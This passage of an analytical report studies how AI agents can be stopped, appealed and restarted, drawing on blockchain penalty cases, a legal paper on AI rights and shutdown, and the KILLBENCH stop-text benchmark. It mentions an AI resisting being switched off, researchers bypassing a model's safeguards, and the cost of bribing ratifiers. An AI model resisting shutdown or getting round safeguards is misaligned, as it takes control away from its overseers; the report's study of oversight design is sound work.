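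Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, said the changes were necessary to prevent a takeover. He had borrowed against MKR on other lending services, where the tokens couldn't vote. Moving those loans to Sky would let the tokens vote again and make a takeover harder. Critics saw the move as a way for him to gain more control and borrow on cheaper terms. Defenders answered that the borrowing fee had gone up, according to Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*.

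Christensen, MakerDAO's founder, already had enough voting power to decide most votes. OAK Research's *Investigation on Governance, MakerDAO's Rebranding, and the Influence of Its Founder* (2024) traced 76,750 of about 96,000 staked MKR (nearly 80%) to him the previous November. Five delegates cast these votes under their own names, so someone reading the results could have mistaken one person's influence for broad agreement.

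The incident also drew attention to how cheaply people could borrow votes. Chaos Labs noted that about $2 million of MKR was available on Aave at less than 1.4% interest a year, or under $80 a day. The available MKR equaled about 2% of the staked votes, but Chaos Labs still recommended cutting the amount anyone could borrow from 1,980 MKR to 1.

None of these four cases includes proof that someone bribed a voter. At Hyperliquid, Sui and Sky, people with concentrated power used it openly, and in the Ukraine case the large voter's motive is unknown. Sui's intervention is the easiest to justify as a rescue, because the theft was clear, the rules were public before the vote, and the foundation excluded its own stake. Sky's is the hardest to justify, since by its own account the danger was unlikely, and the person who stood to gain had most of the votes. People can also buy votes openly. Knight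 and Nelson (2022) report that a single wallet paid $700,000 for extra voting power at Solend, a lending service, and ended up with 90% of the votes.

### Protecting an agent's ratifiers

A conflict-of-interest rule should cover everything a ratifier could gain or lose from the verdict, including shares in the operator, bets against it and the marketplace's tokens. Ratifiers with a conflict would abstain, as the Sui Foundation did with its stake, and substitutes would replace them. Anonymous ratifiers could hide their holdings, so panel members would have to identify themselves, at least to the marketplace.

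Bonds also put honest ratifiers at risk. If a careful ratifier has a 1% chance of losing a $20,000 bond by mistake, the expected loss is $200 per case, twice the fee. Liu and colleagues estimate that rewards of no more than about $480 per dispute would attract enough voters in 99% of the contracts their system could secure. But they assume that checking an outcome costs a voter at most $4 on average and that a trustworthy reviewer punishes only wrong votes. Judging why an agent cancelled its orders would take far longer than checking an outcome.

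The marketplace shouldn't take a ratifier's bond just because the ratifier disagreed with the majority. In Kohli's tests of AI judges, the majority of a split panel was right only 63% of the time. If ratifiers did no better, more than a third of these penalties would punish ratifiers who were right, and ratifiers would learn to guess how the others will vote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that slashing, or taking the bond, has no clear meaning where the rules allow several readings. It would be safer to take the bond only for a proven bribe, a hidden conflict of interest or a vote that contradicts evidence a program can check.

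Published reasons make bad verdicts easier to spot. If a ratifier writes that the supplier's goods never left the warehouse, the supplier can produce the shipping record. But if each ratifier's reasons are published, a briber can also check who voted as promised. The panel could instead issue one joint opinion with unsigned dissents and give auditors the individual votes in confidence. The auditors would then have to be trustworthy, and the briber might try to bribe them instead.

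Random audits work best when more valuable verdicts are more likely to be audited. Suppose a false verdict is worth $100,000 to a briber who needs five votes, so the briber can pay up to $20,000 per vote. If auditors review 10% of cases and detect 80% of the sold votes in those cases, a ratifier with a $20,000 bond expects to lose only $1,600 by selling a vote, and five votes cost about $8,000. Reviewing every case of this size raises the price to $80,000, and also increasing the bonds to $25,000 raises it to $100,000.

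The marketplace could also pay ratifiers who report a bribe offer. If someone tried to bribe a whole panel, any one of its nine members could expose the offer. The marketplace would have to require evidence, or ratifiers could invent offers to collect the reward. Sky once had a similar incentive, a whistleblower bounty in its delegate system, but held a vote in December 2025 on a proposal to remove it (Sky, 2025).

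Limits on votes under common control have to apply to people, not accounts. A cap of 100,000 tokens per account would not have constrained BornTooLate.eth, which could have spread its 1.3 million tokens over 13 accounts. A panel of named people with one vote each avoids this problem, as long as the marketplace checks for shared employers and large debts to the same person. Where votes depend on tokens, the marketplace could count only tokens held for at least a month before the report, which would make borrowing them for a single verdict more expensive. AI judges that run on the same model should share one vote.

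## Appeal, restart and compensation

A panel of ratifiers can make several kinds of error, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a panel permanently stops the wholesale firm's purchasing agent because it believes the agent cancelled forty shipments that were already on the road. If shipping records show that most of the goods never left the warehouse, the panel got a fact wrong, and the appeal has to admit new evidence. If the marketplace's limit on late cancellations came into force a week after the cancellations, the panel applied the wrong rule, and new evidence won't correct that error.

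The panel might get both right and still order a broader stop than necessary. Withdrawing only the agent's permission to cancel dispatched orders would have cost the firm $20 an hour instead of $200. An appeal body that can only uphold or reverse the verdict would have to choose between an excessive stop and no stop. Finally, if panel members took bribes, other people have to rehear the case. Bribes can take months to come to light, so these appeals need a longer deadline than the others.

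### Why few blockchains hear appeals

Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, surveyed the proof-of-stake networks among the 100 largest independent blockchains, plus a few others with unusual rules. They read each network's documentation and sometimes had to ask its developers on chat services. The Ethereum Foundation helped fund the work.

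Alston and colleagues distinguish three ways of applying a penalty. Automatic penalties follow as soon as software detects the act. Conditional penalties grow if other validators did the same thing at about the same time, as on Ethereum. Discretionary penalties need people to make an accusation or set the amount. Automatic penalties are the most common, and appeals exist only "in limited instances", though the paper doesn't say how many.

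Their main example of human judgement is a network called Q. Its constitution lists the offences, but nobody loses stake until a "root node" proposes a penalty. Root nodes are participants who applied for the role, often under their real names, and they also decide the size of the penalty. People on Q therefore judge a case before the penalty, which is closer to ratification than to appeal.

Small penalties may partly explain why appeals are rare. Of the 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake for double-signing, 63 take between 4% and 6%. Three fifths of the double-signing penalties came to about $52 or less, although the largest was $375,600. The survey's figure for Ethereum is the 1 ETH penalty from before the Electra upgrade. A hearing would cost more than $52, and there is little to dispute when a validator has produced two contradictory signatures. A permanent stop costs the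 wholesale firm $4,800 a day, and the decision to impose it may depend on why the firm's agent cancelled some orders, so the firm has much more reason to appeal than most validators.

Alston and colleagues expect automated penalties to spread to AI agents, but they note that agents make decisions under uncertainty and that no set of rules can foresee every situation. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion sensibly. Unlike a program, an appeal panel could take circumstances such as a warehouse fire into account. Alston and colleagues also point out that a penalty doesn't influence an agent's behavior unless the agent's objective includes one. Until then, penalties mainly influence operators.

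### A penalty that waits 27 days

Ethereum has no procedure for reversing a slashing, even one caused by a mistake. Ankr's 39 validators double-signed by accident during maintenance, and to return the money the community would have to change the blockchain's software, as it did after the theft from The DAO.

Polkadot, another proof-of-stake blockchain, delays the penalty instead. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, a slash remains pending for 27 days, during which token holders can vote to reverse it. As of 2025, slashed tokens then went into a common treasury, so they could be returned if the slash proved faulty. The delay matters because a slash can take from 0.01% to 100% of the stake, including money that other people, called nominators, have placed behind a validator.

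A case on Kusama, Polkadot's sister network, shows that such a delay can be hard to use. After a slash in period 7126, the Staking Admin proposal *Cancel Deferred Slash* sought to cancel it but named the period in which the slash had occurred instead of the one in which it was due to take effect. The proposer asked people to vote against the faulty proposal and wait for another, and the faulty one failed.

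In *Cancel Deferred Slash 7126*, Will | Paradox blamed the slash on a software bug. The bug had delayed the report of the slash, and it took more time to get a technical opinion on whether the software or the operator was at fault. Will | Paradox no longer expected a cancellation before the deadline and had already compensated the people who lost money. A commenter asked why the operator hadn't withdrawn the validator after it was down for two sessions.

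An appeal deadline for AI agents should therefore pause while an expert examines the evidence, and a mistake on the form shouldn't use up the time. Polkadot's 27 days would be far too long to keep the agent itself stopped, since a false stop of that length would cost the firm $129,600. A marketplace could stop the agent at once but wait several weeks before taking the operator's deposit.

The nominators on Kusama had lost money through something they didn't control. *Polkadot Moves To End Slashing Fear For Everyday DOT Holders* (Bondarev, 2026) describes a Polkadot proposal to prevent such losses. Each validator would have to put up 10,000 of its own tokens, while nominators could no longer lose their tokens and could withdraw them within 24 to 48 hours instead of 28 days. Fewer innocent people would then need to appeal.

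### Appeals that cost more each time

Kleros, a blockchain-based court, and Augur, a prediction market, let the losing side appeal repeatedly, with more money at stake in each round. Kleros also draws a larger jury each time.

Suppose the wholesale firm's marketplace requires a $500 bond for the first appeal and doubles it with each further appeal. Someone who loses five appeals in a row forfeits $15,500. Each panel has twice as many members as the last, plus one, starting from the original nine, and each member earns $100. An appeal with a chance q of success is worth its bond b only if q is greater than b/(V + b), where V is the appellant's gain from winning. The last two columns of the table show this minimum chance for a firm with $100,000 at stake and a supplier with $1,500 at stake.

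| Appeal | Bond | Total so far | Panel members | Cost of panel | Firm's minimum chance | Supplier's minimum chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500 | $500 | 19 | $1,900 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,500 | 39 | $3,900 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 3 | $2,000 | $3,500 | 79 | $7,900 | 2.0% | 57% |
| 4 | $4,000 | $7,500 | 159 | $15,900 | 3.8% | 73% |
| 5 | $8,000 | $15,500 | 319 | $31,900 | 7.4% | 84% |

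The bonds stop hopeless appeals by people with little at stake. They hardly restrain the firm, which would still find a fifth appeal worthwhile with a one-in-ten chance of winning. The same bond is a much greater obstacle for the supplier, even before its money runs out. If the two sides take turns losing, the supplier must pay for the second and fourth appeals, and a supplier with $1,000 in the bank can't pay for the fourth.

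Outside investors can reduce this advantage. Suppose the winner of an appeal receives the bond that the other side posted in the previous round. An investor who puts up $4,000 for the supplier's appeal can win $2,000. The investor earns $800 on average if the appeal has an 80% chance of success, and breaks even if the chance is two thirds. Because the bonds double each round, the break-even chance is the same in every later round. Investors would therefore help a poor supplier with a strong case, but not one with a 60% chance, however serious the harm. They also can't judge a case if the decisive logs are on the firm's computers.

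The bonds in the table cover only about a quarter of the panels' costs, so other users would have to pay the rest. Most of the benefit comes from the first two appeals. If somebody has bribed 30% of a large pool of ratifiers, enlarging the panel from nine members to 19 cuts the chance of a bribed majority from 9.9% to 3.3%, and enlarging it to 39 cuts the chance to 0.4%. Enlarging a panel of AI judges would help much less, since Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

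Someone must also decide whether the agent may run during an appeal. If each round took 48 hours and the agent could keep working, a guilty firm would gain $9,600 per round, more than the fifth bond, so it would appeal even with no hope of winning. If the agent stayed off whenever a witness appealed, a lying rival could likewise prolong the hold. Applying the latest verdict until a new one replaces it avoids both problems. An innocent firm with an initial verdict against it would still lose $9,600 for each round it needs to clear its name, which is another reason to allow only one or two rounds.

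No procedure for stopping AI agents has run long enough to show how often appeals succeed. Even a low reversal rate would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the first panels were careful or that appeals were too expensive.

### Two draft protocols for agents' disputes

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a procedure for agents' disputes, with messages for filing a claim, answering it, submitting evidence and issuing a decision. People, AI models or a mixture of both decide the case using a method the parties agreed on beforehand. Each entry in the case log contains a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who checks the log can detect a later change. Kotecha notes that this log makes appeals possible, but the procedure has no appeal stage.

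*ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol; Stone, 2026) includes an appeal. It separates questions that a program can answer, such as whether an agent exceeded its written limits, from whether the result was what the customer wanted. According to Stone, about 40% of Kleros cases depend on an ambiguous specification. In ADRP, a panel decides such cases.

Filing a dispute costs 10% of the transaction's value, within limits. The loser can appeal once, for one and a half times the original fee. The deadline for appealing is 12 or 48 hours, depending mainly on the size of the transaction. A panel of five replaces the panel of three, and its decision is final. The first ruling stays on record, but the newest valid ruling applies.

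An appeal needs four of the five votes to overturn a ruling. If each member errs 10% of the time, independently, this would leave 8.1% of wrong rulings uncorrected, compared with 0.9% under a simple majority. Two bribed members could also block any correction. If someone bribed the first panel, the loser would probably not discover it before the 12-hour deadline.

Like Pinto's proposal for contesting agents' actions, ADP and ADRP are Internet-Drafts, not standards. ADP expired in April 2026, although Kotecha's company, Consulate, presents its service as the first to use it. Stone published the current version of ADRP in September 2026, and it expires in March 2027. Stone wants a 90-day trial before general release, partly to find out whether customers will write clear enough specifications.

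ADRP's rulings can release, refund or divide a payment, but they can't stop an agent. Both protocols, like AULA's contractual triggers, also exclude victims who have no agreement with the firm.

### Appealing for a stopped agent

The two drafts would cause problems if a marketplace used them for shutdowns. In ADP, the accused agent receives the claim and answers it, and the dispute service may decide for the other side if no answer arrives in time. An agent on hold can't answer, so a hold could make the firm lose its case by default.

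ADP also requires an agent's signature and an access token for its filings, and whoever stopped the agent may have just revoked that token. In ADRP, only the people or companies behind the agents (their principals) can file a dispute. An agent can flag a problem, but the flag expires after 72 hours or 14 days unless its principal takes it up. Principals can also appoint a representative, such as a lawyer, in advance. But Stone treats an appeal as a new filing and bars filings that rely on a revoked token. Read literally, these rules would prevent the firm from appealing against the revocation.

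A marketplace could avoid this by giving each operator a separate appeal credential when it registers an agent. The operator could use the credential only to read the case file and submit an appeal, and neither the executor nor the ratifiers could revoke it before the case ended. Notices would go to the operator and its representative as well as to the agent.

The appeal also depends on evidence that a careless stop could destroy. An executor should first cut off the agent's access to the outside world, then copy its memory, instructions and unsent messages. Both sides should receive a hash of the copy. The copy may contain the firm's prices and customer data, so an independent expert, not the supplier, should examine it. The copy may also exceed ADRP's 10-megabyte limit on evidence. A log of 17,000 events, like the one from the Hugging Face break-in, would exceed it at one kilobyte per event.

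Restarting an agent can do more damage than the hold did. Suppose the hold begins after the purchasing agent has placed 25 of 40 orders but before its saved memory includes them. If the agent restarts from that memory, it may place all 25 again. At $1,000 an order, the duplicates would be worth $25,000, while a six-hour hold costs $1,200. Before a restart, the operator should compare the agent's records with the suppliers' and check whether prices or deadlines have changed. The agent could begin by reading its messages and proposing orders for a person to approve. It would also need new credentials, as would any helpers whose authority depended on it.

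### Who pays for a false stop

Suppose an appeal clears the purchasing agent after ten days. The firm has lost $48,000, and the witness's bond of $3,333 covers 7% of it, leaving $44,667 for someone to bear.

Making the witness pay all of the compensation would deter almost every small supplier from reporting. If the executor had to pay, a cloud host that earns a few hundred dollars a month from the firm would refuse to join the procedure. Ratifiers should pay only if they took a bribe.

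A fund could spread the loss among all operators. If a marketplace had 1,000 agents and ten such errors a year, the fund would need about $447 per agent each year. Operators would have to know the terms before they joined. MakerDAO could never promise refunds to the people who triggered its shutdown, and few operators would accept the risk of a false stop without a promise of compensation.

Generous compensation would make a new kind of fraud possible. Suppose the firm declares a loss of $400 an hour when its real loss is $200, and has a friend file a false report that leads to a 24-hour hold. The firm receives $9,600 from the bond and the fund together. The friend loses the $3,333 bond and the firm loses $4,800 from the hold, so the two make a combined profit of $1,467. With an honest declaration, they would lose $3,333. The fund could charge higher fees to firms that declare higher losses,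 and ask to see their accounts before paying.

US federal courts face a similar problem with the security they normally require from anyone who asks for a temporary order. The judge sets the amount, and a wrongly restrained party can usually recover no more than that. The applicant therefore knows the maximum cost in advance, and the restrained party bears any loss above that amount. Even an honest applicant may have to pay, because the security is compensation for a loss rather than a punishment. A judge can adjust the amount to the case, but a marketplace that accepts reports within minutes would have to use standard bonds.

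Under ADRP, a filer who loses a frivolous case forfeits the whole fee, but one who loses after bringing new evidence forfeits half. This rule can be harsh even on filers whose complaints are largely right. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but hadn't named the state. The panel refunds 70% of the price, and the customer still forfeits half of the $25 fee.

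A shutdown procedure could likewise return half the bond to honest witnesses who were mistaken. Liars would sometimes pass as honest, so the bond would have to rise. With a bond of $3,333 and no refund, a witness with an 80% chance of success loses $667 on average through forfeited bonds. If ratifiers mistake half of the exposed liars for honest witnesses, the bond needed to deter the rival who gains $3,000 rises to $4,444, but the honest witness's average loss falls to $444. If every liar passes as honest, the bond has to double to $6,667, and the honest witness's average loss returns to $667. The partial refund therefore helps honest witnesses only if ratifiers can recognise some of the liars, and it always requires a larger bond.

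### A hearing for the agent itself

So far, only the operator has stood to lose from a false stop. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask what US law should do if a future AI had a claim of its own because it met the conditions for being a natural person, the legal category for human beings as opposed to companies. Possible conditions include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, moral responsibility and perhaps consciousness. They don't think today's AI systems qualify for such rights, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

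Such an AI would plausibly have a right to continued existence. Alexander and Simon argue that a stop which preserves the AI's weights and current state would not violate that right. It would restrict only the AI's liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's, and the law allows such restrictions if the procedure is fair. US courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, and the value of further safeguards.

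Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted AI without rights of its own monitor the others and quarantine any that showed published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the quarantined AI. If the AI had already done serious harm, a trial with a higher standard of proof would follow the quarantine. The sentence could include deletion, which they compare to the death penalty. A representative chosen in advance would act for the AI while it was switched off. The government might have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals, since an endless suspension amounts to deletion.

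Several of these safeguards would also suit ordinary agents. The wholesale firm needs a representative, a preserved copy of its agent and a date for reviewing the stop, and its own losses are enough to justify them.

The main objection is that rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon attribute this concern to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. They answer that the law would allow a reversible stop, and that an AI that can count on a fair review has less reason to resist being stopped. The claim about resistance rests on a theoretical model in which an AI weighs what it would lose by being switched off, not on tests of real systems.

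Alexander and Simon's answer is also less convincing about what happens after the shutdown. An operator who no longer wants a dangerous agent can leave it off. Under their proposal, the agent's representative could keep asking for a restart, and the government would have to win every review. A single mistaken decision could release the agent, and Alexander and Simon accept that some risk of a repeat offence would remain.

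## Weighing false stops against missed violations

The acceptable risk of a repeat offence depends on how much is lost by avoiding that risk. For a short hold, a designer can calculate this from two hourly rates and a probability.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Suppose a report is true with probability p, a false hold costs h per hour, and a violation does harm worth d per hour. If only an innocent operator's losses count, a hold of T hours costs (1 − p)hT on average. Leaving the agent running costs pdT on average. The hold is the cheaper choice if

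p > h / (h + d)

For the wholesale firm's agent, h is $200 and d is $5,000, so the threshold is 200 / 5,200, or 3.8%. Holds would break even with 25 out of 26 reports false. If the firm's lost work also counted when it is guilty, the threshold would rise only to h/d, or 4.0%.

A hold requires less evidence if it costs less or prevents more harm. Withdrawing the agent's permission to cancel dispatched orders costs $20 an hour, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. If stopping the agent prevents only half of the harm, because many of the cancelled goods are already on the road, the threshold rises to 7.4%.

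### Why a permanent stop needs stronger proof

A 3.8% chance of guilt justifies a temporary hold but not a permanent stop, even though the length of the hold cancels out of the formula, because the suppliers can report the agent again if it resumes work and reoffends.

Suppose a permanent stop costs the firm $144,000 because it needs 30 days to replace the agent. If the panel instead releases a guilty agent and it reoffends, the suppliers know what to look for and obtain a new hold within six hours, after losing $30,000. A permanent stop is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 83% likely to reoffend (144,000 / 174,000). If the suppliers need a full day to obtain the new hold, the threshold is 55%. If nobody notices for the whole 30 days, it falls back to 3.8%. A high standard of proof for permanent stops is therefore safe only where repeat violations are noticed quickly.

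A hold also depends on the probability that the agent is breaking the rules now, while a permanent stop depends on the probability that it would break them again. A firm that has corrected its agent's instructions may be guilty of the past violation but pose little further risk. The hold gives the ratifier time to find out whether the risk remains.

### A thousand reports

These figures are invented. A marketplace receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 20 are true, and six hours are at stake in each. A false hold costs $1,200, and a missed violation costs $30,000. The bond is assumed to deter 90% of the false reports and 20% of the true ones.

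| Policy | False holds | Missed violations | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore every report | 0 | 20 | $600,000 |
| Hold on every report | 980 | 0 | $1,176,000 |
| Require a bond, then hold | 98 | 4 | $237,600 |

Without a bond, 2% of the reports are true, below the 3.8% threshold, so holding on all of them does more harm than ignoring them. With the bond, 16 of the remaining 114 reports (14%) are true, and holds are clearly worthwhile. But the four suppliers who could not or would not post the bond bear just over half of the remaining cost.

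Reviewing 114 reports would also cost $102,600 if a panel of nine charges $900 per case. With seven votes needed for a stop and each member wrong 10% of the time, the panel would clear 5.3% of the 16 guilty agents, or about one. If such an agent runs for another six hours, the expected cost rises by about $25,000. The bonded procedure then costs about $366,000 in total, still $234,000 less than ignoring every report.

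The procedure can still be useful even if the bond deters many honest witnesses. Excluding the panel's costs, the total is $417,600 if the bond deters half of the true reports. The marketplace would do better to ignore all reports only if the bond deterred more than 80% of the true ones, or at least 17 of the 20.

The ranking depends more on how much harm the violations do:

| Harm per hour | Ignore every report | Hold on every report | Require a bond, then hold |
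| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $60,000 | $1,176,000 | $129,600 |
| $5,000 | $600,000 | $1,176,000 | $237,600 |
| $20,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,176,000 | $597,600 |
| $100,000 | $12,000,000 | $1,176,000 | $2,517,600 |

Below $1,225 an hour, ignoring every report is cheapest. Above $44,100 an hour, the marketplace should drop the bond, because losing a fifth of the true reports costs more than the false holds the bond prevents. Between those values, the marketplace should keep the bond.

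Longer holds don't change the ranking if the violation would have continued for just as long, because every cost grows in proportion, but they do if the harm would have ended by itself. Suppose a guilty agent would finish its cancellations within six hours if nobody stopped it. Each hour of the hold after that prevents nothing and costs the 98 innocent firms a total of $19,600. After about 24 and a half hours, the bonded procedure costs more than ignoring every report.

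A narrower hold can make the bond unnecessary. If each report only removed the agent's permission to cancel, and that stopped all the harm, 980 false reports would cost $117,600. Adding the bond would cut that to $11,760 but bring back four missed violations, for a total of $131,760. The bond would then be useful mainly for saving the panel's time, and would be worth keeping if checking a report costs more than about $16. An AI model might do a first check for less.

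Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, use a similar formula to compare emergency powers on blockchains. They multiply the rate of damage by the time needed to contain it, add the disruption caused by the stop, and weight the sum by the probability of an incident. They then add a standing cost for having the power, since people may trust a system less if somebody can switch it off. If the marketplace has 1,000 agents, its saving of $234,000 comes to $234 per agent a year. If operators would pay more than that per agent to avoid outside triggers, they would lose more from the procedure than it saves.

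Nobody knows what operators would pay. Elem and Talmon estimated acceptance on blockchains by running 271 forum and Twitter posts through a program that rates tone from −1 to 1. The average was 0.028, which is weak evidence of what operators would pay. They also treat disruption as a single shock that doesn't grow with the length of a pause, which would be wrong for the wholesale firm because it loses another $200 every hour. Their formula has no separate term for stops that someone triggers when nothing is wrong.

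### Rare catastrophes

Average harm is a poor guide if a few violations cause most of the damage. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which people lost money on blockchains. An emergency stop could in theory have limited the loss in 601 of them, and fewer than 50 of those 601 account for about 80% of the money lost. Elem and Talmon conclude that the losses follow a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. They report a p-value below 0.001, which would normally count against an exact power law, but the losses are heavily concentrated either way.

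Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 true reports concerns a violation that would cost $100 million, while each of the others would cost $10,000. With 20 true reports a year, ignoring them costs an average of $2.2 million a year, nearly twice as much as holding on every report. But in the 98% of years without a catastrophe, ignoring the reports costs only $200,000, so the holds seem to waste almost $1 million. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 82%.

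The bonded procedure would have the lowest average cost, at about $558,000. But it would deter a fifth of the true reports, leaving a 0.4% chance of a $100 million loss each year. Holding on every report would remove that chance for an extra $618,000 a year. If such a loss would bankrupt a marketplace, it might reasonably pay this, and its customers might insist on it, since a bankrupt marketplace can't compensate them.

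When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it accepted that its filters would block many legitimate biology questions, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got some help and each false alarm did less harm than a complete refusal would have.

The cost rule is easy to abuse when the alleged harm is very large. If a violation would cost $1 billion, a $1,200 hold is worthwhile even when the report has only a little more than one chance in a million of being true. The lying rival could obtain a hold by claiming that the purchasing agent was about to poison a city's water. Before lowering the standard of proof, the marketplace should require some evidence that the agent is capable of the alleged harm, such as access to the waterworks' control system.

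### When stopping the agent is dangerous

Some agents do work that people can't safely interrupt. Suppose a hospital's agent orders a drug, and the hospital keeps a four-hour reserve of it. A false hold costs $200 an hour while the reserve lasts and $50,000 an hour once patients go without treatment. If the agent's alleged violation does suppliers $5,000 of harm an hour, a four-hour hold has the usual threshold of 3.8%. A six-hour hold costs $100,800 if the report is false and prevents $30,000 of harm if it is true, so the threshold rises to 77%.

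The hospital could avoid most of this cost by having an employee or a simple program take over the orders. Before an operator joins the procedure, the marketplace could ask how long the agent's work can wait and who would do it while the agent is stopped. Operators have a reason to call all their work essential, so the marketplace should ask for a tested replacement instead of granting an exemption. The operator would also need that replacement if the agent broke down.

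The victims' losses matter here even if the hospital is guilty, because a patient who needs the drug has done nothing wrong. Leaving out losses makes sense when they fall on the guilty operator.

### Balancer's pools with and without a pause

Balancer is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on several blockchains. Users deposit tokens in shared pools, and traders swap tokens with those pools. On 3 November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to drain many of the pools.

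According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the monitoring company Hypernative spotted the first suspicious trades at 07:46 UTC. About 20 minutes later, its emergency controls paused every version 6 pool, the newest affected type, that could still be paused. Hypernative was only partly an outsider, because Balancer had authorised it in advance. AMBCrypto reports that the pause protected $19.3 million and that large depositors could then withdraw their money safely.

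The older version 5 pools could no longer be paused. Their designers had set the pause power to expire so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with it. FXStreet (2025) quotes Balancer as saying that many of the pools "were outside the pause window". ForkLog reports that these pools suffered most of the damage.

Estimates of the total loss vary because people counted different things. Elem and Talmon cite Balancer's own figures of $94.8 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected. Rekt traced $111 million, including thefts from other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code and $12.86 million that was later recovered. The security company PeckShield put the total at $128 million. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* reports that rescuers salvaged about $28 million.

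The difference between the two types of pool suggests that the pause was valuable, but not how valuable. The paused pools held $19.3 million, and the attacker might not have taken all of it. The version 5 pools might have lost much of their money even with a working pause. Rekt lists a single main attack transaction and a single withdrawal for the $91.5 million taken on Ethereum, so a pause 20 minutes after the first alert could have come too late. It could still have helped against later thefts, because the first copycat appeared after 53 minutes.

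An automatic pause made sense because the theft was so fast. About 35 minutes after the first alert, PeckShield put the losses at $70.8 million, or roughly $2 million a minute. At that rate, an alarm with a 1% chance of being right would have justified a pause, even if a false one cost users $20,000 a minute. Nobody seems to have measured what the pause cost users of the version 6 pools.

Other people limited the damage without a switch. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, list $3.9 million that outside rescuers secured and returned. Balancer had promised such rescuers 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per rescue, if they proved their identity. The rescuers on one blockchain didn't identify themselves and gave up their reward. Balancer and the security company Certora also moved $4.1 million out of vulnerable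 pools before anyone attacked them.

A narrow stop worked less well on the blockchain Sonic, where an exchange had copied Balancer's code. Sonic's developers froze the accounts they suspected within two hours, but Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money was still lost, because the attacker could sign a permission that let an unfrozen account move it. An executor who withdraws one of an agent's permissions likewise has to check whether the agent can reach the same result by another route.

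### The cost of halting Berachain

The same attack threatened Berachain, a blockchain whose main exchange also used Balancer's code. According to Rekt, its validators stopped the whole blockchain about two hours after the attack began. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* reports that they did this so developers could change the software and recover users' money. The $12.86 million at risk was recovered.

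Everyone else on Berachain also had to stop, including people who had never used the exchange. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reports that the network was still down early the next morning, about 22 hours after the halt. ForkLog's *Berachain Executes Emergency Hard Fork Following $128 Million Balancer Breach* quotes the Berachain Foundation as saying it wanted essential partners to be ready before the restart. These partners included the services that supply prices for liquidations, the forced sales of borrowers' collateral. Restarting with outdated prices could have triggered some of these sales by mistake. One infrastructure company, Pinax, did not report its Berachain service fixed until 6 November.

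None of these accounts estimates what the halt cost users. Against the $12.86 million alone, 22 hours of downtime would have been worthwhile if it cost all users combined less than about $585,000 an hour. This comparison may overstate the halt's benefit. Rekt credits the recovery both to a friendly hacker who had secured the money during the attack and to the software change, so it is unclear how much would have been lost without a halt. But the halt may also have prevented further thefts, which no count would include.

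### Two AI models withdrawn for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government banned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

An outside report had prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, as Bove (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online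 after a two-week government standoff*.

If Anthropic's account is right, the report was accurate but the danger was small, which makes this close to a false stop. However, most of the public detail comes from the company that lost business, and the government's assessment may have rested on more than the Amazon report. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Without a published reason, outsiders can't judge whether the government applied a sensible threshold.

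Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people" but doesn't estimate their losses from the withdrawal. Many could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, so the loss per person may have been small. But even a loss of one cent a day for 100 million people would total $18 million over 18 days. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the stop also affected other users. An executor that can't tell users apart has to cut off all of them, which increases the harm from a mistaken stop.

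Some disruption continued after the restart. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. A full count of the disruption would have to include these interruptions as well as the 18 days.

### KILLBENCH

A website owner can't switch off a visiting agent but can ask it to stop by putting text on a page. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) test how well this works, using a set of tasks called KILLBENCH. It contains 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for security holes, and 250 harmless ones. All run on copies of websites built for testing. Each agent encounters the stop text on the second page it visits.

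The table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.2. Without a stop text, they completed 78.66% of the harmless tasks. The last column applies the cost rule, assuming, as in the wholesale case, that a malicious task does 25 times as much harm as the loss of a harmless one.

| Stop text | Malicious tasks stopped | Harmless tasks completed | Share of malicious visits needed to justify the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
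| A | 52.90% | 0.80% | 5.6% |
| B | 49.96% | 22.00% | 4.3% |
| C | 31.88% | 1.60% | 8.8% |
| D | 6.12% | 48.39% | 16.5% |

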